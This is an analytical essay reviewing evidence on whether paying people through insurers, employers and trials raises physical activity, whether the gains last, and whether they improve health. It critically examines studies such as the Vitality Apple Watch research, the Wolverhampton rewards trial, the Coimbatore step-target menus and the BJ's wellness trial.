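Because the method compares people with their own past, any lasting difference between them drops out. This is a real advantage over the comparison of participants and non-participants that failed at Illinois. British members who took the watch had already been logging 13.2 active days a month, compared with 12.0 among the others, and that gap doesn't affect the result. (The actual model works in proportions. Its British estimate is 0.245 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.245 − 1 is about 28%.)

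The method can't separate the effect of the watch from the effect of anything else that changes at the same time. Suppose a man gets a warning from his doctor in March, then orders a watch and starts running that same week. He would have run more even without the watch, but there is no sign of that in his earlier records. Hafner and colleagues checked whether members' activity was already rising in the two months before they took the watch, and found no significant increase. That makes a gradual build-up a less likely explanation, but the check would miss people who decided to exercise more and got a watch at the same time. The researchers also included only current members, so anyone who took a watch, lost interest and left the insurer is missing.

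The watch itself could raise recorded activity, because it counts steps that a phone left on a desk misses. Someone who pays £12.50 for an inactive month also has a reason to keep the watch charged and wear it all day. Hafner and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and tested them in two ways.

The first test used members who had logged at least one heart-rate session before they took the watch, and so presumably already owned a decent tracker. The gain in this group was about 11% in Britain and 14% in South Africa, compared with 28% and 44% overall. In the United States it was 26%, from a much smaller sample. Hafner and colleagues rightly concluded that better recording couldn't be the sole explanation, and said they expected a smaller gain because these people were more active to begin with. That is plausible in South Africa, where the group had been logging 16.6 active days a month,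 compared with 13.9 among everyone who took the watch. In Britain the figures were 13.5 and 13.2, a difference far too small to explain why the group's gain was less than half the overall figure. Better recording could account for a large part of the British result. Alternatively, a new watch may be less exciting to someone who already has a tracker.

The second test used gym visits, which the gym verifies and a watch can't inflate. Among members who had been to a gym before, visits rose by 9.8% in Britain, 8% in the United States and 10.5% in South Africa. The British increase was about half a visit a month, from a base of 4.9. These increases are the study's best evidence that some people exercised more, although the man with the doctor's warning might also have joined a gym.

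Hafner and colleagues describe most of their results as associations, but their executive summary also says that the study "confirms" that such an incentive can improve activity. RAND Europe's *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity*, a summary for general readers, repeats the word. The insurer's page, Vitality's *Behaviour change study on physical activity*, goes further with the line "How technology-based incentives drive healthier lives", although the study measured recorded activity and did not test whether anyone's health improved.

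RAND Europe returned to the British members five years later. In *The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit*, Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues (2023) noted that the first study had followed people for only about six months on average. They used records from January 2016 to September 2022 and an interrupted time series, which tests whether activity departs from its earlier trend when a member gets a watch. The first watch was associated with a 40% increase in active days, which appeared to last after the two-year deal ended. The increase was 13% for a second watch and 11% for a third. Strenuous days held up better than total active days. The longer follow-up makes brief enthusiasm a less likely explanation for the first study's result. It doesn't establish how much of the 40% is extra exercise, because members still chose whether and when to take each watch, and the watch still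 counted their activity.

### Starting with the least active

The largest increases in this research come from the people who recorded the least activity at the start. Hafner and colleagues looked separately at members who were obese and in the least active quarter. In Britain, 6% of this group took the watch, compared with 25% of the whole British sample. Those who took it recorded 160% more active days, a rise of 5.7 from a starting point of 3.6. An insurer would want to recruit more people from this group.

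Some of that rise might have happened without a watch, because of regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme reading tend to give a less extreme one next time, even without any treatment. A member who broke an ankle or left her tracker in a drawer would record very few active days and land in the least active group. Her recorded activity would then rise once the ankle healed or she wore the tracker again.

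*The impact of short-term incentives on physical activity* (Hajat, Hasan and colleagues, 2019), a study by Vitality's own staff, followed 11,881 British members from two years before the weekly rewards began until two years after. It had no control group. Average active days rose from 60.8 to 94.8 a year, and from 8.5 to 47.1 among the third who had been least active. The paper reports the latter as an increase of 554%, but 47.1 is 554% of 8.5, so the increase is 454%.

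Regression to the mean can't explain all of the increase, because it should have reduced activity among the most active third, whose activity rose by 17%. Days with points for steps rose from 19.3 to 59.3 a year, while days with a gym visit fell from 38.6 to 29.7. Members may have exercised outdoors instead of at the gym. But the study ran from 2013 to 2017, when wearable trackers were becoming more popular, and a person who links a tracker for the first time can earn points for steps on more days without being more active.

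Hajat and colleagues anticipated this objection, pointing out that members also reported more exercise in a health questionnaire, up from 142 minutes a week to 207, and that nobody paid them for giving a higher answer. This counts against the idea that only the recording changed, but it is weaker evidence without a control group, since staff at BJ's also reported more exercise while researchers detected no change in their clinical measures. The reported fall in the risk of death is weaker still, because Hajat and colleagues calculated it from the recorded activity and published links between exercise and mortality, not from observed deaths.

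### A trial with a movable goal

A randomised trial inside an insurer's scheme could avoid most of these problems, and researchers at the London School of Economics have run one. It tested whether inactive members do better with a target within their reach than with the standard one. Costa-Font (2025) registered it in a public database of economics trials as *Personalised Step Thresholds and Physical Activity Incentives*.

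The insurer, a British company that the registry doesn't name, emailed members with little recorded activity, and 997 joined the study app. After six weeks of baseline records, the researchers excluded 283 to keep the sample to people with low activity. The insurer had already classed 394 of the remaining 714 as "low engaged" and 320 as "unengaged", and the researchers randomised each class separately.

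For the next six weeks, everyone received a £5 Amazon voucher for each week in which they met the goal of 12 points. The 322 controls earned points on the insurer's standard schedule. The others had personalised thresholds, which began on easier schedules where fewer steps earned the same points, and the unengaged members started on the easiest. People with personalised thresholds moved to a harder schedule if they kept meeting the goal and back a level if they missed it two weeks running. All but 85 of them could also earn a £15 bonus for meeting the goal in all six weeks. The main comparison was between the 307 people who had both the personalised thresholds and the bonus and the 322 controls, who had neither, so it tested the combined effect of the two.

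The people with personalised thresholds met their weekly goal more often. The researchers detected no increase in their average weekly steps.

These results are compatible because each person's goal depended on their own schedule. For example, a member called Colin might walk 4,000 steps every day whatever the insurer offers. The standard schedule might give 3 points for 7,000 steps, and an easier one 3 points for 3,000.

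| | Standard schedule | Easier schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Colin's steps each day | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Points each day | 0 | 3 |
| Points each week | 0 | 21 |
| Weekly goal of 12 points | Missed | Met |
| Steps each week | 28,000 | 28,000 |

If everyone in the trial were like Colin, and the schedules stayed fixed, the share of weekly goals met would rise from 0% to 100% without anyone walking an extra step. In the real trial, success would have moved Colin to a harder schedule, which he might have failed. But even a few easy weeks at the start would raise his average above that of an identical person in the control group. The revised registry entry reflects this by describing the measure as success under a person's own schedule, with no common step threshold across the groups.

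An easier goal could still be worthwhile because it might keep people in the scheme long enough to form a habit. People who never earn anything have little reason to stay. The number of goals met can't show whether this happened, so step counts are a better guide.

The registry entry reports the step result in words, with no estimate or confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the trial ruled out a useful increase or was too small to find one. Some weeks of data are also missing, more in some groups than in others, because people stopped using the app, failed to link a device or had trouble sending their data. The main analysis averages only the weeks that remain. If someone in the control group gives up on 7,000 steps and deletes the app, their failed weeks drop out of the average, and the control group looks more successful than it was. If this happened more often in the other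 groups, it would instead make the personalised thresholds look more effective than they were. The researchers tried different assumptions about the missing weeks.

Costa-Font also registered the trial late, in March 2025, about a year after it ended. Researchers register trials in advance so that they can't choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. The first entry described 20,200 members, an eight-week programme and four primary outcomes, with daily steps listed first. A revision in February 2026 changed the sample to 714 participants and the length to six weeks, made weekly goals the only primary outcome, and moved daily steps to the secondary outcomes.

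The first registry entry contained several notes that details still needed checking, so it may have been a careless description rather than a plan the researchers later abandoned. Even so, the registry can't show that weekly goals were the main outcome before anyone saw the results. The revised entry does report the disappointing step result, which counts in the researchers' favour.

*Status incentive and peer spillover effects on physical activity habits*, a paper hosted by the London School of Economics, also uses data from an unnamed British insurer but reports a more favourable result. It found that members who had to reach a threshold to gain a higher status became more active, and that the change persisted after the incentive ended, especially among people with weak exercise habits. The study draws on members' records over time, so the same questions about timing and recording apply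 to it as to the RAND studies.

### Vitality's personalised targets

In July 2026 Vitality launched personalised step targets for its less active British members (Vitality, 2026). The company uses AI to find people who have linked a device but do little recorded exercise. It then offers them a lower daily target and raises it over time. More than 10,000 members enrolled between the start of an initial trial and June.

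Vitality said that members in that trial who had been reaching 5,000 steps less than once a week began doing so nearly three times a week. Nine weeks after the trial ended, activity among the least engaged members was up by 73%. Emile Stipp, the head of Vitality AI, concluded that "personalisation works".

The registry doesn't name the insurer in the London School of Economics trial, and Vitality's announcement doesn't name the researchers in its study, so we can't assume they are the same study. They also have different weaknesses as evidence. A 5,000-step day means the same thing before and after the programme, so Vitality's main figure avoids the problem of the movable goal. But Vitality reported no control group, and it had picked these members because their recent activity was low. Some would have recovered from an illness or started carrying their phones again anyway. The figures also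 can't show that personalisation was responsible, because the same members were receiving rewards and guidance in the app.

Vitality's announcement also links walking 5,000 steps three times a week to as much as three extra years of life. That estimate comes from the records of a million members, and people who keep walking regularly for years differ in many other ways from people who don't.

### A discount for losing weight

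Insurers and employers can also reward people by lowering their premiums, and one trial of this approach measured body weight, which is hard to inflate. *Premium-Based Financial Incentives Did Not Promote Workplace Weight Loss* (2016) reported on 197 obese employees in a workplace wellness programme, each with the goal of losing 5% of their body weight. The trial randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no financial incentive, and the other three could earn rewards worth $550. The first of these three would get a lower premium the following year, the second would get it from the next pay period after reaching the goal, and the third took part in a daily lottery unrelated to premiums.

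| Incentive | Average weight change after 12 months |
|---|---|
| None | +0.1 pounds |
| Lower premium the following year | −1.2 pounds |
| Lower premium straight away | −1.4 pounds |
| Daily lottery | −1.0 pounds |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a pound or two. But the goal for someone who weighed 220 pounds was to lose 11, and the average loss in every group was a small fraction of that. Paying the discount sooner made no detectable difference either. The researchers suggested that employers try larger incentives or different designs instead of the usual premium adjustment.

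## Whether paid activity rises and whether it lasts

The weight-loss discount made no detectable difference whether people received it straight away or the following year. Besides timing, an employer can change an incentive's size, how certain it is, whether it is worded as a gain or a loss, and how hard its goal is. Researchers have varied all of these in trials that pay for steps or gym visits, but fewer trials have included measurements after the payments stopped.

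### The parts of an incentive

A larger payment should lead more people to meet the goal, but much of the extra money can go to people who would have met it for less, as with the screening rewards at Illinois. In a walking programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, more than half of the money paid for walking that people were already doing, according to J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*.

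Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that incentives in India raised daily steps by about 20%, but paying more often had no effect. They tested more frequent payment because exercise takes effort today and improves health years later. Participants seemed impatient about effort rather than money. Another contract used this impatience by paying for a day's walking only if the person also met the goal on enough other days, and it worked better for more impatient people. Under such a contract, walking today preserves the chance to be paid for walking tomorrow, which appeals to someone who thinks tomorrow's walk will be easy.

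Patel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested the certainty and framing of payments in one trial. They gave 281 overweight employees a goal of 7,000 steps a day and randomly assigned them to four groups for 13 weeks.

| Incentive | Days on which people met the goal |
|---|---|
| None, only daily feedback | 30% |
| $1.40 for each day they met the goal | 35% |
| A daily lottery worth about $1.40 on average | 36% |
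| $42 credited each month, minus $1.40 for each missed day | 45% |

People offered a sure payment and people entered in a lottery met their step goal about equally often, and neither group differed significantly from the controls. The group that stood to lose money met the goal significantly more often than the controls, although the rise in its average daily step count narrowly missed significance. A person who met the goal every day would have earned the same from the sure payment as from the scheme with money to lose, so the two schemes differed only in whether the money felt like something to win or something to keep.

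The framing also affected what the researchers got for their money. In the gain group they paid $1.40 on 35% of days, or 49 cents per person per day, and people met the goal on 5 more days in every 100 than the controls did. That is $9.80 for each extra successful day. In the loss group they paid 63 cents per person per day for 15 more days in every 100, or $4.20 each. (The first figure is very uncertain, because chance could explain the 5 days.)

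Later researchers cite this trial as evidence that loss framing works better than gain framing, for example in *Optimizing intervention components for sleep promotion in children*. The trial supports that less firmly than the citation implies, because the loss group's significant advantage over the controls doesn't establish a significant advantage over the gain group. Other researchers have since used the design. *Effectiveness of behavioural economics‐based financial incentives and social feedback on glycaemic control* describes a trial in Hong Kong that gave adults newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes a credit of HK$1,000 (US$128) and took back HK$40 for each week they missed their step target, for up to 25 weeks.

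### Wolverhampton: paying for steps and for fruit

The Department of Health and Social Care, which runs health policy in England, funded a trial that varied the size of the payment. Its free app, Better Health: Rewards, ran in the city of Wolverhampton from February to October 2023. Tagliaferri, Brown and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Evaluation of a financial incentives scheme to support healthy eating*, written for the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that evaluated the trial for the department.

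About 34,900 people, or 17% of the city's adults, agreed to take part. To enter the trial, they had to connect a fitness tracker, which the scheme gave free to anyone without one, and provide at least four days of activity data and a record of what they had eaten. Of these, 12,767 did so. Some participants could earn seven times as much as others for the same walk, so the researchers randomised whole households to keep people who lived together on the same rewards.

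Every week for 20 weeks, each participant could choose up to two challenges from a list of twelve, two on physical activity and ten on diet. Someone averaging 6,000 steps a day could aim for 6,500 and earn 100 points, or stay at 6,000 and earn 50. Everyone earned points on the same terms, but the points were worth different amounts of money.

| Group | People | Value of 100 points | Most they could earn from challenges | Extra fruit and vegetables per day at five months |
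|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7,791 | £0 | £0 | – |
| Low | 1,900 | £0.50 | £26.15 | 16 g |
| Medium | 1,532 | £2.50 | £130.75 | 18 g |
| High | 1,544 | £3.50 | £183.05 | 29 g |

The controls also had the app, a tracker and points, so the trial isolates the effect of the money but can't show whether the app and tracker made people more active. Everyone could also earn up to £70 for supplying data, so people in the low group could earn more from filling in surveys than from changing their habits.

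After five months, people in the three paid groups walked 42 more steps a day than the controls, with a 95% interval from 170 fewer to 254 more. They also recorded 1.1 more minutes a day of moderate or vigorous activity. Neither difference was significant. The step result is more informative than many non-significant ones because the whole interval lies below 371 steps, the gain that Tagliaferri and colleagues had calculated the trial could reliably detect.

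The design of the challenges may explain part of this. The app stopped encouraging people to add steps once they reached 8,000 a day, and participants averaged 7,438 before the trial, so many could earn little more by walking further. The app also offered five times as many challenges for diet. The medium group walked 617 more steps a day than the controls, but the high group showed no such gain, and Tagliaferri and colleagues think the medium group's result was probably due to chance.

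Reported diet did change. People in the paid groups reported eating 187 grams of fruit and vegetables a day, compared with 166 among controls. The difference of 21 grams (interval 14 to 28) is nearly two extra portions a week. Reported fibre intake rose by 0.35 grams a day, but sugar, saturated fat, total calories and self-reported weight did not change significantly.

Money appeared to work for fruit and not for walking, but this may partly reflect how the researchers measured each. A tracker counted steps, while participants reported their diet in one or two online questionnaires about everything they had eaten in the previous 24 hours. Their answers averaged about 1,200 calories a day, which is so low that people must have left a good deal out. The comparison would still be roughly fair if both groups forgot equally often. But people earning money for diet challenges spent weeks logging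 food swaps and uploading receipts or photographs, which may have made them better at remembering fruit, or keener to mention it. Remembering one more 80-gram portion a week would add 11 grams a day, over half of the reported effect.

Some of the 21-gram gain is probably real. Participants received the same payment for the questionnaire whatever they said they had eaten, so they had no direct financial reason to exaggerate. The reported gain was also largest in the high group, which is what we would expect if money changed what people ate, though the differences between the paid groups were not significant. The researchers changed their rules for discarding implausible diet records after they and the department had seen the first results, which is another reason for caution. They made the change to correct a misreading of how the national diet survey cleans its data, and they consulted the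 trial's steering committee.

Many participants also stopped supplying data. By month five, 72% of the controls had no usable activity data, compared with 61% of the high group. For diet the figures were 56% and 41%. Tagliaferri and colleagues gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left, but they could judge resemblance only by characteristics recorded at the start.

### Days when the tracker was hardly worn

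The step result depends on which days are counted. Under the trial's original rules, the researchers discarded any day when a participant wore the tracker for less than six hours and, where possible, replaced it with the same weekday from the two weeks before or after. They also ran a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on such choices. In it, they kept those days and used nearby weeks only to fill in missing ones, which increased the number of people in the step analysis by 39%.

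The estimated gain rose from 42 steps a day to 256 (interval 71 to 442) and became statistically significant. Activity rose by 1.9 minutes a day. The report's abstract attributes these figures to trackers worn "over a longer period of time", but its methods section describes the reverse.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Better Health* (2025), the government's summary of the trial, leads with the 256 steps. There is a reasonable case for that choice. Some step counts came from participants' phones, and the researchers couldn't tell which, so a short wearing time didn't prove that a day's count was incomplete. The larger sample also included more men, more young people and more people from poor areas.

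However, including the short days makes the result depend on when people chose to wear the tracker. Suppose two neighbours walk equally far each day and both wear their trackers for three hours. One earns money for steps and wears hers on her evening walk, while the other wears his at his desk. Her recorded total will be higher although she walks no further. Tagliaferri and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They found no clear difference in wearing time between the groups, but comparing wearing times wouldn't reveal this problem, because both neighbours wear their trackers for three hours.

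The two intervals overlap from 71 to 254 steps, so both analyses are compatible with a small gain. Even 256 steps is only about two and a half minutes of brisk walking.

### After the money stops

Tagliaferri and colleagues didn't follow participants after the payments ended, but they cite an earlier review of 23 studies. It found that incentives raised daily steps by an average of 607 while they lasted, and that a difference of 514 remained three to six months after the incentives ended. Results from individual trials are more mixed.

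In Patel's trial, the group that stood to lose money lost its advantage during the 13 weeks after the payments ended. *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* tested a similar incentive, combined with a game that included support from friends or family, on overweight American veterans. Veterans given both walked about 1,200 more steps a day than controls during the 12-week programme. Over the next eight weeks, the difference fell to 564 steps a day and was no longer statistically significant.

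The largest gym trial is a "megastudy" led by Katy Milkman of the University of Pennsylvania, in which teams of researchers tested 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reported that 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful one gave people 125 bonus points for coming back after a missed workout. The points were worth 9 cents, according to Penn Today, so the reminder and encouragement may have mattered more than the money.

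Only about four of the 54 programmes (8%) had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, and chance alone would make two or three look significant even if none had a lasting effect. But each programme had only about a thousand members, too few to detect a small effect. When the researchers pooled the programmes that had worked during the four weeks, they found that some of the increase lasted.

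Larger payments may have a bigger effect on activity after they end. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a review of workplace trials, describes one that paid $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. At a later follow-up, gym use was higher than in the control group by 3.6 percentage points among employees who hadn't belonged to the gym before and by 9.3 points among those who had.

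BE ACTIVE followed people for longest. Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues randomly assigned 1,062 American adults with heart disease or a high risk of it to a control group, a game, a loss-framed payment, or both the game and the payment. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *BE ACTIVE* (2024), says that these methods raised daily walking by about 10% and kept it up for a year. The programme ran for that whole year, so this shows that people didn't tire of it, but not that they kept walking more after it ended. The payment alone added 492 steps a day compared with the controls, and the game and payment together added 868. Six months after the programme ended, the group that had had both was still walking 576 more steps a day than the controls, a significant difference.

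*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a loyalty scheme for physical activity behaviour change* (Hunter, Murray and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial among office staff in Northern Ireland that went badly from the start. The scheme was modelled on a shop's loyalty card. The 457 employees offered it carried a key fob, which sensors detected as they passed through parks, along footpaths and by bus stops near their workplaces. Each minute of activity earned a point towards shopping vouchers. The researchers capped the daily points and checked the times between sensors in case anyone was driving round the route.

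Hunter and colleagues measured steps with sealed pedometers that had no connection to the points. At six months, as the scheme ended, the employees offered it were walking 336 fewer steps a day than the control group of 396, and the confidence interval excluded any benefit. At twelve months they were walking 570 fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many people had dropped out of both groups, and the six-month comparison covers only 57% of those who joined.

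Vouchers seem unlikely to make people walk less. Participants redeemed only 39% of their points and recorded at least ten minutes of activity on just a quarter of the possible days. The tracking system had faults early on, and several employers were reorganising, which left staff worried about their jobs. These problems might explain why the scheme failed to help, but not why it would reduce walking. Hunter and colleagues randomised 37 work groups from nine organisations, so the reorganisations may by chance have affected more of the groups offered the scheme.

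| Trial | Difference from controls during payment | Difference after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania employees, money to lose | Met the goal on 45% of days, controls on 30% | No significant difference over 13 weeks |
| Veterans, game and money to lose | About +1,200 steps a day | +564 over 8 weeks, not significant |
| BE ACTIVE, game and money to lose | +868 steps a day over 12 months | +576 over the next 6 months |
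| Northern Ireland loyalty card | −336 steps a day at 6 months | −570 at 12 months, not significant |
| Gym megastudy, 54 programmes | 45% raised visits, by 9% to 27% | 8% had a measurable effect |
| Wolverhampton, original analysis | +42 steps a day at 5 months, not significant | Not measured |

The step figures suggest that when there is a gain, part of it often lasts for a few months. The two programmes with the largest lasting differences combined money with a game, so those differences can't be attributed to the money alone.

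### Does payment weaken people's own motivation?

Critics of incentives argue that payment can weaken people's own motivation, which would be more serious than the effect fading. Self-determination theory, an influential psychological account of motivation, distinguishes doing something for its own sake from doing it for a reward. On this view, paying Joan for a walk she already enjoys may teach her to think of walking as a job, so that when the money stops she walks less than if she had never been paid. Economists call this crowding out.

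A drop in activity after the last payment does not by itself show crowding out. Suppose Joan walks 6,000 steps a day without an incentive and 7,000 with one. If she then goes back to 6,000, the payment's effect has ended but it has done no harm. Crowding out would leave her below 6,000, at 5,500 for example. A trial can detect this by checking whether the paid group ends up walking less than the control group, whose step counts also reflect any effects of the season or the novelty of a tracker.

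Most of the trials in the table offer little support for the theory. Patel's groups ended up no different from their controls, the veterans and the BE ACTIVE participants stayed ahead of theirs, and the employees paid $10 a visit kept going to the gym more often. People who were already keen could still have become less active without this showing in the average. In Wolverhampton, people who were active at the start recorded 0.7 fewer minutes of activity a day if they were in a paid group, but the interval runs from 2.7 fewer to 1.4 more, which is weak evidence either way. The researchers had also planned to ask participants about their motivation, but only 64 people answered at month five.

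The Northern Ireland results fit the theory best, because the voucher group walked less than the controls and hadn't caught up six months later. Yet Hunter and colleagues read their trial as evidence against the theory. In questionnaires, the voucher group scored higher than the controls on intrinsic motivation at four weeks and six months, and at four weeks they were no more likely to say they exercised for money. The scheme also included goal-setting and encouraging emails, which may have raised these scores.

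I would give the questionnaires less weight than that. The same people reported an exercise habit about half a point stronger than the controls did on a five-point scale, while their pedometers showed them walking less.

The scores show that people felt more positive about exercise, but this didn't lead them to do more of it. Because of this and the scheme's own failures, the trial is a poor test of crowding out, though it doesn't rule it out.

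### Letting people choose their target

A goal that suits one person can be too easy or too hard for another. The British insurer's personalised thresholds helped people meet more goals but produced no detectable increase in steps. Rebecca Dizon-Ross and Ariel Zucker had more success with personalised goals in a study of 6,882 adults in Coimbatore, India, who had diabetes, high blood pressure or early signs of them (*Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, Econometrica, 2026).

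If targets are based on how much people say they walk and every target pays the same, an active person does best by pretending to be inactive. Dizon-Ross and Zucker instead paid more for harder targets. Participants could choose 10,000 steps a day for 16 rupees, 12,000 for 18 or 14,000 for 20 (about 29 US cents).

A man who already walks 12,000 steps would earn 16 rupees with the lowest target and 18 with the middle one without walking any further, so he has no reason to choose the lowest. He could earn another 2 rupees by walking 2,000 more steps, and he may think that worthwhile. A woman who walks 7,000 would need 3,000 extra steps to earn 16 rupees and a further 4,000 to earn another 4 rupees, so she will probably choose the lowest target. Each of them picks a suitable goal without anyone having to check what they say about themselves.

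The main results are in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. Every participant had a pedometer, and the contracts lasted four weeks.

| Group | Daily target | Payment for each day met | Average steps a day | Average payment a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedometer only | None | None | 7,192 | None |
| Fixed target | 12,000 | 20 rupees | 7,720 | 5.9 rupees |
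| Choice | 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 | 16, 18 or 20 rupees | 8,140 | 6.3 rupees |

The fixed target added 528 steps a day, and the menu added another 420 for almost the same money. Each 100 extra steps cost about 1.1 rupees with the fixed target and 0.7 with the menu. The brief describes the menu's gain as an 80% improvement, which is 420 divided by 528. The 420 figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing two large groups who both had a reason to inflate their counts. The 528 figure relies on a pedometer-only group of 207 people.

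Participants chose targets that matched their activity levels, much as the researchers had hoped. J-PAL reports that 80% of the least active fifth chose the lowest target, compared with 20% of the most active fifth. Paying more for harder targets was essential. In another group, where all three targets paid the same, the more active participants tended to choose easier ones, and people walked no further than with the fixed target.

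The researchers also tried basing targets on past behaviour. They recorded how much people walked before the contracts began, gave the more active ones harder targets, and paid everyone 20 rupees for each day they met their target. This worked about as well as the menu, though J-PAL judges it less cost-effective on a large scale because someone has to keep collecting the data.

Basing targets on how much people already walk also gives them a reason to walk less while researchers are measuring, in the hope of an easier target. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2022), in *Can price discrimination incentivize behavior change?*, an early draft based on part of the sample, found that people instead walked more on average during this period, apparently because they wanted a hard target to push themselves. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, put less emphasis on this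 wish for commitment and reported only limited manipulation. They also warned that people in a larger programme might behave differently, because they would have more time to learn that walking less in the first week makes the money easier to earn.

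## Whether paid behaviour improves health

Offering people in Coimbatore a menu of step targets got them to walk further, but an employer like Joan's would want to know whether the extra walking made anyone healthier. A three-year trial of a wellness programme at BJ's Wholesale Club tracked results from the initial offer through to blood tests and medical bills.

### The trial at BJ's

BJ's runs about 200 warehouse stores between Maine and Florida. According to J-PAL, its full-time workers earned about $25,000 a year on average and its part-timers $10,000, so they were less well off than the university staff in the Illinois trial.

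Song and Baicker (2020), in *The Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health Care Spending*, set out the design and their planned analysis before they compared any three-year outcomes. They excluded 41 stores that were remote or had different insurance, leaving 160. They chose 20 of these at random to start the programme in January 2015, and added five more for the second half of the trial. A dietitian spent about eight hours a week at each store, leading classes, cooking demonstrations and team contests on nutrition, exercise and stress. The programme had 12 modules over the three years, each lasting 4 to 10 weeks, and participants earned $25 to $50 for finishing one.

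Nurses took measurements at the stores with the programme and at an equal number of comparison stores, and staff in both groups filled in the same health questionnaire. Payroll records covered all 160 worksites, and insurance claims covered the roughly 37% of staff on the company's health plan.

Only about 35% of staff completed at least one of the eight modules in the first 18 months, according to WJCT's *How Well Do Workplace Wellness Programs Work?*, a public radio report. Staff turnover also limited how much of the programme employees received. The first 20 stores had roughly 2,400 employees at any one time, about 118 per store, but 4,037 people worked there during those 18 months.

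Song and Baicker tested 80 outcomes in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019).

| Outcomes at 18 months | Number tested | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Health and habits, by employees' own report | 29 | 2 |
| Clinical measures, such as blood pressure and cholesterol | 10 | 0 |
| Medical spending and use of care | 38 | 0 |
| Absence, time in the job and performance | 3 | 0 |

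The two exceptions were regular exercise and active weight management. At the programme stores, 69.8% of staff reported exercising regularly, compared with 61.9% at the comparison stores, and 69.2% reported actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gains were 8.3 percentage points (interval 3.9 to 12.8) for exercise and 13.6 points (7.1 to 20.2) for weight management. Self-reported sleep, food choices and general health did not differ significantly between the groups.

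The results were similar after three years. BenefitsPRO (2021), a trade publication, quoted Song and Baicker's estimate that the programme raised the share of staff managing their weight by about 11%. MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement* (2021) reported no significant difference in health, medical spending, absence or job performance between the 25 stores with the programme and the 135 without it. Reported habits had not improved further since the 18-month survey.

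Fewer than half of the staff completed the 18-month surveys and screenings, though the rates were similar in both groups of stores. Employees who enjoyed the dietitian's classes may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire, which could inflate the reported gains. The payroll and claims results don't have this weakness, because they didn't depend on anyone volunteering.

### Why better answers need not mean better health

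Employees' reports could have changed even if their behaviour barely did. The questionnaire listed golf and raking leaves, alongside brisk walking, as examples of moderate exercise. Someone who had taken a module on physical activity might be more likely to count gardening as exercise. The question about weight was even looser. It covered whether people had been trying to lose weight, or trying not to gain any, in the past month, so someone who had gained weight could truthfully answer yes.

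Song and Baicker could partly check these answers against step counts from 985 employees at the programme stores who used a tracker in 2017. Those who said they exercised regularly logged about 32,000 more steps a month (roughly 1,070 a day) than those who said they didn't, so the exercise answers were related to actual walking. Those who said they were managing their weight logged about 5,000 more a month, but with a standard error of about 10,000, this is not evidence that they walked more. The step counts also can't show whether the extra people who said yes because of the programme were walking more, and only people who had completed certain modules got a tracker.

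A real change in behaviour can easily be too small, or limited to too few people, to show up in a clinical average. If the exercise reports were entirely true, and 8.3 more people in every 100 went from no exercise to 150 minutes a week, the minimum in the question, average exercise across all staff would rise by about 12 minutes a week. If taking up exercise lowers a person's systolic blood pressure by 4 points, the staff average would fall by 0.083 × 4, or about a third of a point. A trial would need to be very large to detect that.

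TRIPPA, a trial in Singapore, found a larger change in behaviour but no improvement in health. Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*, randomly assigned 800 employees to a control group or to receive a Fitbit tracker alone, with cash rewards, or with donations to charity. For six months, members of the cash group could earn S$15 for a week with 50,000 steps, or S$30 for a week with more than 70,000. The researchers measured activity with a separate device unconnected to the payments.

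At six months the cash group was doing 29 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week than the controls (interval 10 to 47). Six months after the payments stopped, the difference was 15 minutes and no longer significant, while the group given only a tracker was doing 37 minutes more than the controls. Weight, blood pressure and the other health measures did not improve in any group at either point. The cash may have undermined the habit that the tracker alone encouraged, as crowding out would predict, although the cash group didn't fall below the controls.

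### When the measure itself misleads

A surrogate can also mislead when the change in it is large and real. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to receive either the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported that 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

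In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had published a condition for a trustworthy surrogate, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the target outcome, the condition is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A useful surrogate must predict the outcome, and once you know a person's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment they had must not improve the prediction. If extra heartbeats had met both conditions, patients with equally few would have faced the same risk with or without the drug. The drug group had fewer extra beats, so it should have had fewer deaths, but it had more than twice as many deaths. The drugs could cause fatal heart rhythms, a danger that a count of extra beats didn't capture.

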